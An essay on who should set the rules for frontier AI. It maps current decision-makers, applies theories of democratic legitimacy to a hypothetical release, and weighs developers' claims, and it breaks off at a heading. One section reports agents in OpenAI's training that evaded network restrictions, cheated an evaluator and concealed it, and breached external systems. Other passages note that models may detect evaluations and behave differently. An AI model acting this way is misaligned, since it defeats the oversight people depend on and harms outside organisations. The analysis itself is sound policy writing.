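# Who Should Have a Say in the Rules for Frontier AI Development

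## The decisions at stake and who makes them now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a court judgment or help design an experiment without being built specifically for any of those tasks. The term has no fixed threshold, because the most capable models keep improving. One definition, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a system that qualifies this year may well not qualify next year.

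A developer is a company that trains such models. According to the Center, a progressive think tank in Washington, the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also building frontier models in the United States, as are DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

The group is small because frontier AI is so expensive to develop. To train a model, a developer runs vast amounts of text, code and images through many thousands of specialised chips, often for months, then trains the result further on practice tasks. This takes data centres, a great deal of electricity, and researchers whose skills are still scarce. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months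 to August 2026. That figure is the maximum value of commitments that run for years, and training a single model costs far less. Still, very few companies, and not many governments, could make such commitments.

### Six decisions and their present holders

"The rules" for frontier AI cover at least six separate decisions, and a company or government that makes one of them may have no part in another. The table shows who makes each decision for developers based in the United States, as of December 2026.

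| Decision | Who makes it in practice | Who can only advise, press or warn |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train a more capable model | Company leaders, answerable to their board | Staff, outside scientists, government testers |
| How fast to proceed | Each company's leaders, for that company alone | Investors, staff, rival companies, other governments |
| Which safety tests to require | Mostly company leaders, within some duties under EU and state law | Outside evaluators, government testers |
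| What values and limits to give the model | Company leaders | Members of the public who send comments, outside experts |
| When to release it, and to whom | Company leaders and the US executive | Outside evaluators, individual members of Congress |
| What to do after an incident | Company leaders first, then any authority with legal powers over the harm | Outside investigators, congressional committees, the UN's scientific panel |

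Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, describes much the same pattern in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026). He writes that a small number of private companies make many of the important choices about what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, but that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. A government may leave these powers unused for years and then use them within a week, which is roughly what happened in the United States in June 2026.

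**Training.** An American developer needs nobody's permission to start training a model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up government testing of advanced models but expressly creates no licensing requirement for their development or release. As Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out, a president needs an existing statute or a new one from Congress to require permits, and the order relies on no statute.

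Inside the company, the chief executive usually decides, but the board can overrule or replace them. Outsiders often cannot tell who approved a particular model or who objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to record each such decision and who made it. They also observe that a release is the last of what may be hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Anyone who controls only the release therefore gets a say only after those earlier decisions have been made.

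**Speed.** Nobody sets the pace of the whole field. A company sets its own when it decides how many chips to buy, how much research to hand over to AI and how long to spend on testing. It cannot slow its competitors, and when the heads of several laboratories said in September 2026 that progress was too fast, each could speak only for his own company. Each government can regulate only within its borders. Investors don't decide on training runs, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that they have already bet on fast progress, and that the money committed makes slowing down harder.

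Congress could take over this decision but so far has not. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills on 4 December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Only one, the draft SAFE AI Act, deals directly with pacing, which means deliberately slowing how fast frontier models become more capable. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after passage, which is a long time in this field, and the draft has only one Republican backer.

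**Safety tests.** A developer chooses most of the tests its models must pass. CAISI also tests models before release, but only when a company agrees. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models available for such tests since 2024 and that other leading laboratories have since done the same. Under the June order, the National Security Agency (NSA) leads a separate, classified assessment, which covers only how well models can attack and defend computer systems.

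The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and a 2025 California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Both laws leave much of the choice of tests to developers. The six American companies that signed a White House accord in September have also promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the accord is nonbinding.

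Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish three capacities that are held by different parties, namely building a system, checking it and stopping it. Companies build the systems and make the decisions about them. Outside testers can examine a system and warn of problems, but they generally have no authority to stop it.

**Values and limits.** Developers write documents that describe how a model should behave, what it should refuse and whose instructions it should follow, and then train the model to fit them. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that these documents offer the most effective way to influence alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what people intend. They are hard to regulate in the United States because a law about their contents raises First Amendment free-speech problems.

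The public has had a small part in these decisions. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its models and took comments for six weeks. The draft forbids a model to resist correction or shutdown, widen its own task without authorisation, adopt goals nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. People who commented had only the weakest kind of say, because they were consulted but Microsoft kept control of the final wording. Anthropic's published rules also forbid its models to resist being shut down. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of both rules but observe that neither settles who has the authority to shut a model down.

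**Release** is the decision that changed hands most in 2026, at least in part. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only, and said the government had requested this. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in all but name. The Center is an advocacy group and a critic of this administration, but the central fact, that OpenAI limited the launch at the government's request, comes from the company's own statement.

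How far the executive's control extends is hard to say. On paper, a developer may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count. The administration finished the detailed framework in August and did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking in October which models it covers. (Conner also wrote the Center's analysis, so the two are not independent witnesses.)

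The framework has two large known gaps. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it leaves out open models, which anyone may download and run, and it relies on cooperation from developers, which Washington cannot expect of Chinese laboratories. The gap for open models matters because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

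### The incident at OpenAI

The sixth decision, what to do when something goes wrong, drew little public attention until the summer of 2026. The incidents involved agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on computers without a person directing each step. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around restrictions on their network access and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

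All of this happened during training and testing, so a government that reviews models only before their release would have had no occasion to step in. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's own engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. For those two months, the company was responsible for deciding how to respond but did not realise that a significant decision was needed.

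OpenAI then brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR agreed to a short review of specific questions and said explicitly that this was not a full investigation of causes. OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports on 26 August, but Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) found that the company had still left some things undisclosed. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the working systems of real organisations.

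Public authorities had some power, but they became involved only afterwards. The EU and California laws oblige developers to report certain serious incidents. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, though it is unclear how that would apply to a company whose agents did so without instruction. Members of Congress demanded testimony and stricter oversight, according to *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. Hendrix (2026), in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, opened a panel discussion in Washington on 11 September by reading out headlines, including the Wall Street Journal's "Congress is suddenly waking up to the AI doomsday threat".

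### The UN panel's brief

Ten days later, on 21 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI incident, as world leaders gathered in New York. The UN General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, and it has 40 experts from all regions.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, named three conditions that could lead there: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together in a real system. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports this finding and warns that stopping this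 incident gives no assurance about more capable agents. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

The panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers, but it issued no recommendations, including on who should act. It observed that failures can cross company and national borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It also suggested that countries may increasingly need to treat AI safety as part of their collective security, and not only as something for companies to manage. If so, a company's board and its home government may be too small a group to make these decisions, though the panel did not draw that conclusion.

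Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel's brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and pushes aside a tested remedy, the legal liability of companies. They have a point about emphasis, but the two sides are closer on the facts than that title implies. The panel's own press release gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The panel considers it a more serious problem that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide it.

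The disagreement affects which of the six decisions matter most. If the trouble was ordinary carelessness, courts and regulators can penalize developers after the harm, much as they do other careless companies. If the trouble lies in how developers train agents, the early decisions about training and speed matter most, and outsiders now have the least say in those.

Four parties claim a share in decisions about frontier AI development. Developers already make most of these decisions and can argue that they understand the systems best. Elected officials can point to the voters who chose them. Citizens may reply that they should decide a matter this large themselves, by referendum or through an assembly chosen by lot. The fourth party is other states, including China and Russia, whose people would live with the consequences of an American company's mistake but had no part in choosing the company's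 leaders or the government that oversees it.

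## What a say is and what makes it legitimate

A say in these decisions can be large or small. One government may want only a warning before a dangerous model is released, while another may want the power to stop the release. Whether either is entitled to what it wants depends on what makes such a decision legitimate. Political theorists were working on that question long before frontier AI existed.

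A hypothetical case makes their answers easier to compare. A company in a democracy has built a model and can release it tomorrow. Everyone agrees that the model has a 99% chance of bringing great benefits, nearly all of them to the company's own country, and a 1% chance of doing grave harm throughout the world. The country, which has 5% of the world's adults, holds a referendum, and 60% vote for release. Everyone in every other country objects. Real forecasts are never this simple, but because everyone in this release case agrees on the facts, they can only be arguing about who has the right to decide.

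### Forms of a say

The table lists forms of a say from weakest to strongest and shows what each would give a foreign government in the release case.

| Form | What the holder can do | What a foreign government would get |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Learn of the decision, ideally before it takes effect | The test results, a week before release |
| Consultation | Put a view to those who decide | A chance to object, which the company may ignore |
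| A vote | Cast one share of a joint decision | A ballot alongside the home country and all the others |
| A veto | Block the decision alone | The power to stop the release, whatever the others want |
| Sole decision | Decide without anyone's agreement | Full control over whether the model comes out |

Information barely counts as a say, since a government that is only informed has no part in the decision. But the other forms are worth little without it. The forms are also only roughly in order of strength. A veto gives its holder more power than a vote to block a decision, but the holder cannot use it to make the company build a safer model. One vote among nearly 200 governments may achieve less than a well-timed private objection.

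Companies offer consultation more readily than the stronger forms. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, report that technology firms have tended to keep control of these exercises. The firms choose the questions and keep the right to judge whether the advice is feasible, a weakness that Sherry Arnstein described in a 1969 essay on citizen participation. Interviews with AI practitioners suggest that commercial laboratories ask the public for quick input on narrow points and seldom ask which problems to work on. Even a company that consults many governments could ask only about the wording of a safety notice, and not about whether to release the model.

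People can also have some influence without speaking. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, say laws can provide this influence by requiring decision makers to review how their choices affect others. Such a duty is weaker than a vote, but it may protect people who have no organisation to speak for them.

### Power, authority and legitimacy

The company in the release case has the power to release its model because it controls the computers that run it. Authority, by contrast, is a right to decide, and it gives others a reason to go along even when they think the decision is wrong. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane call this a content-independent reason in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), and they treat such reasons as part of what legitimacy means. In their example, a club member who has agreed to follow the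 rules has a reason to obey even a rule that seems useless.

The 40% who voted against release are in much the same position as the club member. They took part in a fair vote under a constitution they live by, and they probably owe the result some respect. A farmer in Kenya who considers the release reckless had no part in the vote or the constitution. The company can expose the farmer to the danger, but it is hard to see why the farmer should accept its right to do so.

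Buchanan and Keohane distinguish two meanings of "legitimacy". An institution is legitimate in the moral sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. When people argue about whether the World Trade Organization (WTO) is legitimate, they are arguing about whether it has the right to make trade rules, not about what the public believes.

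*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) uses the sociological sense of legitimacy for practical reasons. Social media platforms gave people far more ways to speak and organise, yet the public still came to question why a few firms should set the rules. Abiri argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI system could meet the same resistance. Companies and governments therefore have good reason to care what people believe, but those beliefs can't settle the release case, where people in one country would consider the decision legitimate and people everywhere else would consider it illegitimate. Beliefs can also be mistaken, for instance when people accept a ruler who controls their newspapers. The question of who should decide is therefore about legitimacy in the moral sense.

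A decision can be legitimate without being just. Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons for not requiring legitimate institutions to be fully just. First, people disagree so much about justice that they could not support a common institution if each insisted that it be fully just. Second, even if they agreed, progress towards justice needs working institutions, so refusing to support imperfect ones would obstruct that progress. Someone can therefore think a regulator's decision is wrong and still accept that the regulator had the right to make it.

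### Votes, results and procedure

In his 1999 work on the European Union, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens taking part in making the rules, chiefly through elections. Output legitimacy comes from how well the rules solve people's problems. The two ideas echo Abraham Lincoln's formula of government by the people and for the people (Schmidt 2010, *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*). Scharpf considered both necessary but concluded that the EU had to rely mainly on output legitimacy, because Europeans did not see themselves as one people. The world's population has even less sense of being one people.

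Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, added a third source, which she calls throughput legitimacy. It comes from fair procedure between the vote and the result. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) gives five criteria for it: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to organised interests.

Measured by input, the release has solid support at home and none elsewhere, and a higher turnout would not change that. Output is harder to judge. In 99 cases out of 100 the model will do what the company hoped and the decision will look wise, but a good result doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking. One country also gets nearly all the benefit, while everyone shares the danger. On procedure, the company could do a good deal for foreigners by publishing its tests, letting outsiders repeat them and answering every objection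 in public. The Kenyan farmer would then know why a foreign electorate had overruled the rest of the world, but would still have no vote.

Schmidt observes that different levels of government can provide different sources of legitimacy. In the EU, voting happens largely in the member countries, while policy results and consultation come mainly from the EU's own institutions. Rules for frontier AI could develop similarly, with international bodies testing models and hearing objections while people vote in national elections. But EU governments sit together in a council that passes EU laws, whereas the farmer's government has no seat in any body that decides on the release.

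### A standard that does not require global democracy

Buchanan and Keohane wanted a test of legitimacy for bodies such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund, which make rules for whole countries although no world electorate chooses their leaders. They reject the common view that such a body is legitimate if states set it up by legal consent, because many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, and it is unclear how their signatures could give anyone a right to rule. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critical analysis of their proposal, describes the same concern in a wider literature, that international institutions have gained power faster than anyone has justified it and that state consent alone cannot justify it. Buchanan and Keohane also reject as unrealistic the opposite view, that global bodies must meet the democratic standards people now apply to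 states.

Under Buchanan and Keohane's own standard, democratic states must continue to consent to an institution, so that citizens can influence it through the governments they elect. The institution must not commit serious injustices, such as persistent violations of basic human rights, and it must bring benefits that the feasible alternatives would not. It must keep to its stated goals and procedures, provide the information outsiders need to judge its work, and remain open to their challenges and to changes in its aims. Buchanan and Keohane offer this standard "for the time being" and expect to revise it as institutions change.

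An international body with the power to block dangerous releases could pass this test without a worldwide election. But the release case has no such body, and the standard doesn't specify who may decide until one exists. Also, if the consent of democracies is necessary, the company's home country can refuse its own consent and so keep decisions about the most dangerous releases for itself, even though its electorate is the only one that expects to gain from them.

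### Qualities that fall short of authorisation

Authorisation is the act by which the governed give someone the right to decide. Defenders of the company might say that it is open about its tests, means well, employs the best experts and makes products the public likes. These are good things in a company, but none of them amounts to authorisation.

Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, describe two ways to authorise a body beyond the nation state. People can elect it directly, as EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or a body with that kind of mandate can delegate part of its authority. Private organisations can also receive delegated authority, as the International Committee of the Red Cross did when states gave it a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor humanitarian law. Technology companies have received authority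 in neither way. Erman and Furendal allow that such companies could become "agents of democracy", which strengthen values such as openness, but this would not make them "democratic agents", which are authorised by the people they decide for.

Transparency is only part of accountability. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a three-part account by the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to see what the decision maker does, a competent body must be able to demand a justification, and that body must be able to impose consequences. A company that publishes every test result meets only the first requirement. Rost adds a problem specific to frontier AI, that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. A company that publishes the results of such an evaluation in good faith might therefore still mislead the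 public.

Even sincere good intentions have a mixed record. Fung and Gray recount Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich's study of the Gates Foundation's work against AIDS in Botswana. The foundation gave about $100 million, and deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality spiked over the same period. Some critics think the foundation's high salaries drew doctors and nurses away from ordinary care, though this is open to dispute. Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that the people of Botswana should have had influence over the programme even if it had only done good, because it is disrespectful to decide what is best for other adults without asking them. The same objection applies to a company that writes a careful constitution for its model.

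Expertise is a harder case because it sometimes does settle who should decide. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* gives the example of a university exam. The course's teacher should set the questions, since this is likely to produce the best exam. That expertise is a good reason for the university to delegate the task, but the teacher's authority comes from the delegation, which the university can revoke. In the release case, everyone accepts the engineers' estimate of a 1% risk of grave harm. Whether that risk is worth taking is a question of values, on which engineers have no special knowledge.

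That leaves popularity, which can mean sales or votes. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley notes that about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, and argues that these users' wishes deserve weight even if most people dislike AI. That's fair, but someone who buys a chatbot subscription does not consent to a danger on anyone else's behalf.

Votes confer more legitimacy than sales do, but there are limits to what a majority may decide. Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic, where Muslims want to buy land for a mosque and the whole town votes on what to build. The mosque would probably lose, and Masley considers that an abuse of majority rule. The example supports a minority's freedom to build what others dislike, which seems to help the company's case, except that the mosque endangers no one. Masley makes an exception for great dangers and thinks ordinary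 people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours can get nuclear weapons. It is also hard to see why a majority that may not block harmless things merely because it dislikes them may expose outsiders to grave danger for benefits it wants.

The referendum gives the home government good grounds to permit the release under its own law. Whether it also gives the company a right against the farmer in Kenya depends on who should have taken part in the vote.

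### Whose consent counts

Democracy can't settle by itself who belongs to the people, because someone must first determine who may vote on that question, and so on without end. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, takes this regress from the political theorist Frederick Whelan, who called it the boundary problem. In practice, wars, treaties and inheritance set the borders, and the people inside them became the voters.

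The all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, offers a way to judge those borders. The idea goes back at least to Roman law, where a maxim in Justinian's code held that what touches all alike must be approved by all. The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave it its best-known modern form in 1970. He thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw problems with it. It might mean that people who pay more tax deserve more votes, or that a city needs a different electorate for schools than for building permits. Dahl also recalled a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because American politics affected his country so profoundly.

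Fung and Gray illustrate the principle with a story similar to the release case, from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which gives some countries milder weather and others worse storms. Texas doesn't object and the federal government hardly notices, but one country sends soldiers in response. Fung and Gray argue that even if the United States were well governed and its people supported the scheme, those harmed abroad would still have no democratic way to influence it.

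### Goodin's argument for including nearly everyone

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, the philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) turns Dahl's doubts into a conclusion. He begins with a puzzle about the phrase "affected by a decision", which the release case shows well. Suppose only people whom the decision actually affects may vote on it. If the vote goes against release, nothing changes in Kenya and the farmer had no right to vote, but if it goes in favor, the farmer faces the risk and did have that right. So nobody can draw up the list of voters until the result is known, and the result depends on who is on the list.

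Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom the decision could possibly affect. That means anyone who would gain or lose under any option on the ballot. It also means anyone whom other options would have affected, because someone decided which options to put on the ballot. By this reasoning, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on nearly everything that any government decides.

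Who gets a say under the all-affected principle depends on whether it covers people whom a decision actually, probably or possibly affects, three versions listed by Angell and Huseby (2020) in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*. The release will probably harm no one, so the "probably" version leaves out the farmer and nearly everyone else who objects. That can't be right for a danger this large, unless exposing people to a risk already counts as affecting them. The "possibly" version includes the objectors, but it would also include them if the risk were one in a billion. A workable principle needs a threshold between the two, and the idea of affected interests doesn't determine where to set it.

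In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin (2024) argues that once actions reach far beyond borders, the reasons for giving votes to neighbours also support giving them to distant people. The usual reply is disbelief, since foreigners cannot vote in other people's elections. Goodin answers by asking why voting followed territory. Neighbours are almost certain to deal with one another, often and on many matters, with deep effects, so it made sense for them to decide together. Goodin imagines a country sealed off from the world, rather like Japan before Commodore Perry arrived in the 1850s, whose government does nothing that affects or binds anyone outside. There, every theory of who should vote gives the vote to the same people.

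Goodin also suggests that distant people could vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as regions in a federal state control some subjects and not others. This limit makes the idea less strange, since the Kenyan farmer would not help elect the American president but might help choose rules for dangerous models. By Goodin's own measures, the case for this is good but incomplete. The possible effect on the farmer is deep and wide, and companies release frontier models often, but the effect is far from certain, and certainty was one of the reasons for giving neighbours a vote.

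### The all-subjected principle

Many theorists prefer a narrower test, the all-subjected principle, under which only those bound by a rule should have a say in it. Abizadeh gives one of the strongest arguments for a principle of this kind, though without rejecting the wider one. The argument starts from personal autonomy, the ability to set and pursue one's own projects. Coercion always invades autonomy because it puts one person under another's will. This is true even when the coerced person has plenty of options, as a slave with a generous master might. State coercion therefore needs a justification. For a democrat, this means the people subject to it must be able to take part, as free and equal persons, in deciding on it, so even good laws would be unjustified if an enlightened autocrat imposed them.

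Abizadeh then applies the argument to borders. Border guards use force and threats against foreigners as well as citizens, so a state owes democratic justification to both, and no country may set its border policy alone. Miller (2010) replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* that prevention differs from coercion. Miller argued that keeping someone from doing one particular thing may restrict their freedom but need not undermine their autonomy, and gives them no right to vote. Abizadeh (2010) defended the original conclusion in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, another critique, would limit the right to vote to people whom a state coerces involuntarily and indefinitely, which excludes most foreigners.

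None of these writers was thinking of a dangerous product. The release does not subject anyone in Kenya to commands or threats of punishment. Under the all-subjected principle, the farmer therefore has no say, and the referendum decides the matter.

A comparison makes this result more troubling. Goodin points out that states commonly claim the right to prosecute anyone, anywhere, who counterfeits their currency. Such a law binds everyone on earth, so the all-subjected principle would give the Kenyan farmer a vote on the counterfeiting law of the company's home country, which will almost certainly never matter on the farm, but not on the release that might kill everyone there. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best version of the principle has serious difficulties. They would treat subjection to law as one of the ways a decision can affect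 people, which would make the narrower principle part of the wider one.

### Weighting the say by the stake

If the all-affected principle gives almost everyone a say, perhaps not everyone needs an equal one. Angell and Huseby argue that each person's vote should count in proportion to how much the decision affects them. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals would fail if votes counted equally, but weighted votes would pass them all and give each person the result that matters most to them.

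In the release case, five of every 100 adults in the world live in the company's country, and they split three to two in favour of release. The other 95 oppose it, so with equal votes the company would lose 97 to 3. The result is less obvious if votes are weighted by how much each voter has at stake. Home voters favour release by one vote, against 95 foreign votes, so release wins only if the average voter at home has more than 95 times as much at stake as the average foreigner.

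The danger has only a 1% chance of coming true. If a stake is the size of a possible gain or loss multiplied by its probability, a foreigner's stake is one hundredth of the grave harm, and a home voter's stake would have to be almost as large as the grave harm itself for the release to pass. If the harm is death, the release must be worth nearly a life to each person at home. A model that saved most of the population from an early death could conceivably meet that standard, but an ordinary commercial product could not. If a stake instead means the worst that could happen to someone, whatever the odds, the release loses by a huge margin. Angell and Huseby leave open how to count interests that a decision only possibly affects, so their proposal doesn't determine which measure to use.

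Other theorists would weight votes differently. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give every person the same total amount of voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. The farmer could then use much of it on this release but would have less left for the next one. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would adjust the weights by how well off people are, which would strengthen the objections from poorer countries.

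One worry is that rich investors, who have billions at stake in the release, might claim enormous voting power. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money need not mean a large interest. A small group about to lose a place on which their way of life depends may have more at stake than a billionaire with a bad investment. This seems right, but someone would have to measure these interests, and that person would hold much of the real power.

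States could avoid the measuring by making agreements that each is free to join or refuse. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) sees this freedom as the real advantage of such a system over global democracy when stakes are unequal. The freedom to refuse works for trade, where a country that declines a treaty mostly forgoes its benefits, but it does little for Kenya, which will face the same 1% risk even if it refuses to sign anything. Thomas Christiano also points out, in a chapter that Fung and Gray summarise, that the party with more at stake often has less bargaining power because its alternatives are worse. States that build no frontier models have little to offer a developer in exchange for caution.

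### A vote or a protection

Some critics think the search for the right electorate is a mistake. Valentini distinguishes who should decide, how they should decide and what they should decide, and argues that affected interests mostly bear on how the decision is made. Decision makers should often consider the people their choice affects, but that doesn't give those people a share in making it. In an example she takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, a rejected suitor may be heartbroken but has no right to vote on whom someone else marries. Job candidates don't sit on the hiring committee, however much the result matters to them.

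The marriage example is persuasive because people have a right to choose their own spouse and no one has a right to be chosen. The release case differs on both points, since no company has a right to endanger the whole world and the farmer has a right not to be killed. Valentini's argument weakens the all-affected principle as a general rule, but it does little to support the company's case.

The farmer may need protection more than a vote. Fung and Gray report Anna Stilz's argument that minorities often lose votes on matters vital to them, and that at the global level many people would lack the information to vote well. Stilz also fears for self-determination, which she understands as government by people who share values and priorities. If outsiders who don't share them can vote, the group no longer governs itself. This is a serious objection to foreign votes on a country's schools or taxes,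 but a much weaker one to giving foreigners a say over dangers the country imposes on them.

Joseph Carens argues that in immigration policy, what governments decide matters more than who takes part in the decision, because some policies are unjust whoever votes for them. By the same reasoning, the release might be wrong even if a narrow majority of the world's people had approved it, since those who voted no would still face the danger.

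The all-affected principle does not support protecting countries by giving each one a veto. Stopping the release would also affect people at home, who would lose its benefits, and a veto would let any one government deny those benefits to everybody else. Most technologies carry some small chance of harm abroad, so a veto over each of them would halt a great deal of useful activity.

A general limit on risk would be more workable than having the farmer vote on each release. States could forbid anyone to impose more than a certain risk of grave harm on people in other countries. But whoever sets the limit decides in advance whether the company can proceed, since a limit of one in a million would stop the release while 2% would allow it. The farmer therefore has as strong a claim to a say in setting the limit as in the release itself.

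## The developers' claim to decide

No developer claims that the public chose it to make these decisions. In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of the American television programme *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. "No one," Amodei said. "Honestly, no one." He added that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making such decisions.

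Developers therefore need another justification, and they and their defenders have offered four: developers know the most about the systems, they own them, they can act faster than a legislature, and, since someone must decide before there is law, a careful company is better than a careless one. Amodei has used at least three of these arguments, most prominently in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026).

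### Knowledge

The premises of the argument from knowledge are that the people who best understand a dangerous technology should make the decisions about it and that nobody understands frontier models as well as the companies that train them.

The second premise is mostly true. When Anthropic opened its offices to outside evaluators in October, it wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between their understanding of its systems and its own. Regulators start out knowing even less. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives an example from Anthropic's own safety policy. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company that notices this can rewrite its policy more easily than a legislature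 can rewrite a statute.

But even the people who know most may not know enough, as OpenAI showed when it was slow to recognize its own incident. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Insiders and outsiders also read the same evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

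The first premise has a bigger problem, which also arose in the release case. How much risk other people should bear is a question of values. A developer might reply that facts and values are hard to separate in practice, since even choosing which tests to run involves judgement about which dangers matter. That is right, and it is a good reason for any regulator to consult developers closely and hire people who have worked for them, but it doesn't justify letting developers decide alone. Some of their advantage also comes from secrecy and would shrink if they published more.

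### Ownership

Owners may generally do what they like with their property unless a law forbids it. Developers own their models and own or rent the computers that run them, and few laws forbid them to train or release a model. On this argument, developers have the right to decide which models to train and release, just as a publisher has the right to decide which books to print.

Ownership protects developers from some kinds of interference. A government would have alarming powers if it could order a company to build a model its staff thought dangerous, or take over a finished model for its own purposes. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable for either governments or companies to have full control of it safely.

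Property rights, however, do not include a right to endanger other people. An aircraft's owner still needs permission to fly it over a city. Amodei accepts this comparison and wants rules for frontier AI modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. The rules would include a power to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests.

Defenders of ownership can answer that courts already deal with such dangers by making owners pay for the harm they do. This works for ordinary accidents, but it works badly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and not at all if nobody is left to sue. It also does little for people abroad, who may have no practical way to bring a case in an American court. So ownership supports a developer's right to hold a model back much more strongly than its right to release it.

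### Speed

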